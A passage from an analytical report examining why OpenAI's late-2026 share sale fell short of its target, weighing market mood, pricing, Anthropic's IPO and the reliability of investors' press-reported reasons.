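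Commitments fell after the revenue correction was already well known. Wheatley's headline on 22 October still described OpenAI as "closing on" $30 billion, but by 30 October it had $11 billion. In those eight days, Anthropic published its IPO filing and Alphabet's results alarmed stock investors. If OpenAI was close to $30 billion on 22 October, outside events are the most likely reason it lost so much of the money so quickly. But CNBC's sources may have greatly overstated demand to promote the deal.

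#### The lower price did not bring in enough buyers

If price had been the main obstacle, the cut should have brought in most of the buyers OpenAI needed, but it didn't. One could still blame price by supposing that the amount investors would accept fell again in late October. However, almost any share will sell at some price, so "too expensive" would then fit every failed share sale. The useful question is why investors came to value OpenAI at less than they had in September.

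Investors who were thinking about the IPO had a good reason to hesitate. Someone who buys at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and wants a 15% return after a year needs OpenAI to list at about $1.44 trillion, which is more than the $1.4 trillion that investors had just objected to. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improved, and anyone who agreed with them had reason to wait for the IPO.

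In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) calls this a "down-round trap" and argues that public investors would choose Anthropic over OpenAI unless OpenAI came at a heavy discount, because OpenAI's quarterly operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's. OpenAI would be worth only about $880 billion at the multiple of revenue that Anthropic's IPO buyers paid, but about $1.3 trillion at the multiple implied by Anthropic's share price on 4 December. Using the same multiple for both companies favours OpenAI, given its losses, but the trap is still less certain than Pejic suggests because it depends heavily on how Anthropic's shares are doing when OpenAI lists.

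The price cut may also have won OpenAI less goodwill than it hoped. Some backers were irritated that the company presented the lower valuation as a benefit, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.

OpenAI had enough cash to keep its price unchanged. 박 reports that it had more than $130 billion at the end of September, well above the roughly $100 billion that the March money alone would have left. At the average burn rate in OpenAI's own forecast, that would last more than two years. The December reports therefore describe OpenAI failing to sell shares on its chosen terms, but they don't show that it was about to run out of money.

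#### Demand had not returned by 1 December

If funds were holding money back for Anthropic's IPO, they could have released some of it once they knew how many shares they would get. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced the IPO above its formal range. A company can normally do that only when investors ask for more shares than it is selling, so many funds probably received fewer than they wanted. Yet OpenAI's round was still unfilled on 1 December, which counts somewhat against the idea that funds were merely holding money back for Anthropic.

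The test is weak, though. Less than two weeks passed between the listing and the Financial Times report, with Thanksgiving in the middle. A week before the report, Anthropic's shares were at about $82, just below their IPO price, and they did not pass $110 until 1 December. Investors with a small loss on one AI company were unlikely to rush into another. Funds that got all the Anthropic shares they wanted had no money to release, so one would not expect a rebound from them.

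CNBC's $15 billion figure would further weaken the explanation that funds were saving their money for Anthropic. If the figure is right, OpenAI raised about $4 billion in the six days after the first close, when those funds should have been most reluctant to invest. OpenAI gave investors its strong third-quarter results on 10 November, in the middle of those six days. That would fit the explanation that investors had been worried about growth, but CNBC's report came too soon after the results for most of them to have decided on that basis.

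The other claim about Anthropic, that it made OpenAI look expensive, is better supported. Kitson reports that some investors saw OpenAI's much larger losses as a reason to price it differently from Anthropic. Faisal similarly writes in the summary that the IPO price made OpenAI's valuation harder to defend. Both points come from December, after investors had seen the results of the listing.

#### Anthropic could still raise money

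Anthropic raised a final total of about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 in the IPO, 147 million more than in the base offering. Those extra shares brought in about $12.2 billion, more than OpenAI's entire first close.

The remaining $26 billion or so came from a private placement, a sale of shares to chosen investors outside the public offering. The placement is more comparable to OpenAI's round than the IPO is, because it was not open to the general market. Anthropic raised almost as much this way as OpenAI had originally wanted, though Anthropic's investors had the advantage of buying into a company that was about to have a public share price.

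A general loss of interest in AI doesn't easily explain this, even though investors bargained hard over Anthropic's price. But Anthropic had the strongest recent financial results of any AI company, so its success doesn't prove that a weaker one could have raised $30 billion. Other technology companies took out loans and sold bonds that autumn, but this is also weak evidence because lenders judge different risks than share buyers do. As far as the coverage shows, no other unlisted AI company tried to sell shares on OpenAI's scale in those weeks.

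The market and OpenAI's finances plausibly both contributed. Investors can buy into several AI companies and overlook their weaknesses while money is plentiful, but they drop the company they trust least when it gets scarcer. That would explain why the commitments shrank in a week of falling share prices and why the fall hit OpenAI so much harder than Anthropic.

The two causes are also hard to separate because bad news about OpenAI can move the whole market. AI shares fell on 8 October after the revenue correction. In December, the Journal's report on missed targets prompted a sell-off of technology shares, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026). An investor who cut a commitment because AI stocks were falling may have been reacting indirectly to OpenAI's own problems.

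### How far to trust investors' reasons

The Financial Times article of 1 December contains support for all four explanations. One investor said the "air has come out of the bubble". Others complained about opaque accounts, called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO, or expected a listing below $1.25 trillion. Each may have described their own reasons accurately, but six sources are very few for a round that involved large funds, venture capital firms, foreign state investors and private banks. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how typical they were.

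Investors also had reasons besides bargaining down the price to choose their words carefully. Someone who bought in March would rather blame the stock market than admit to having overvalued the company. A fund that declined but hopes to invest at the IPO has reason to be polite. Complaints about price and disclosure help a buyer bargain, since OpenAI could respond to either with better terms.

The adviser's remark is limited evidence because it describes only that adviser's wealthy clients, who may have disliked the company, the price, or owning shares they couldn't sell until 2027.

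OpenAI's executives at least spoke on the record, but they were selling the shares. Altman's claim that investors were bullish is true of some, since $11 billion is a lot of money, but it doesn't explain why the company had to give others more time to commit.

Much of the apparent agreement in the December coverage arises because Faisal, Landymore, Kitson and The News International all summarise the same Financial Times reporting. They add detail but no further sources, and they disagree in places. Faisal attributes the warning about a price below $1.25 trillion to two investors and applies it to the IPO, whereas Kitson attributes it to analysts and applies it to the current round. Kitson also writes that OpenAI's number of business customers had doubled, while Faisal writes that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled. Faisal's version is probably the accurate one, because Friar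 had made the same claim about the enterprise business in November.

The best evidence would be a list of the investors OpenAI approached, showing how much each first offered, how much it finally paid and when it changed its offer. A cluster of cuts on 29 and 30 October would suggest that the market caused them, while cuts soon after 8 October would suggest that the revenue correction did. Nobody has published such a list, and the press has not named any investor that reduced its commitment.
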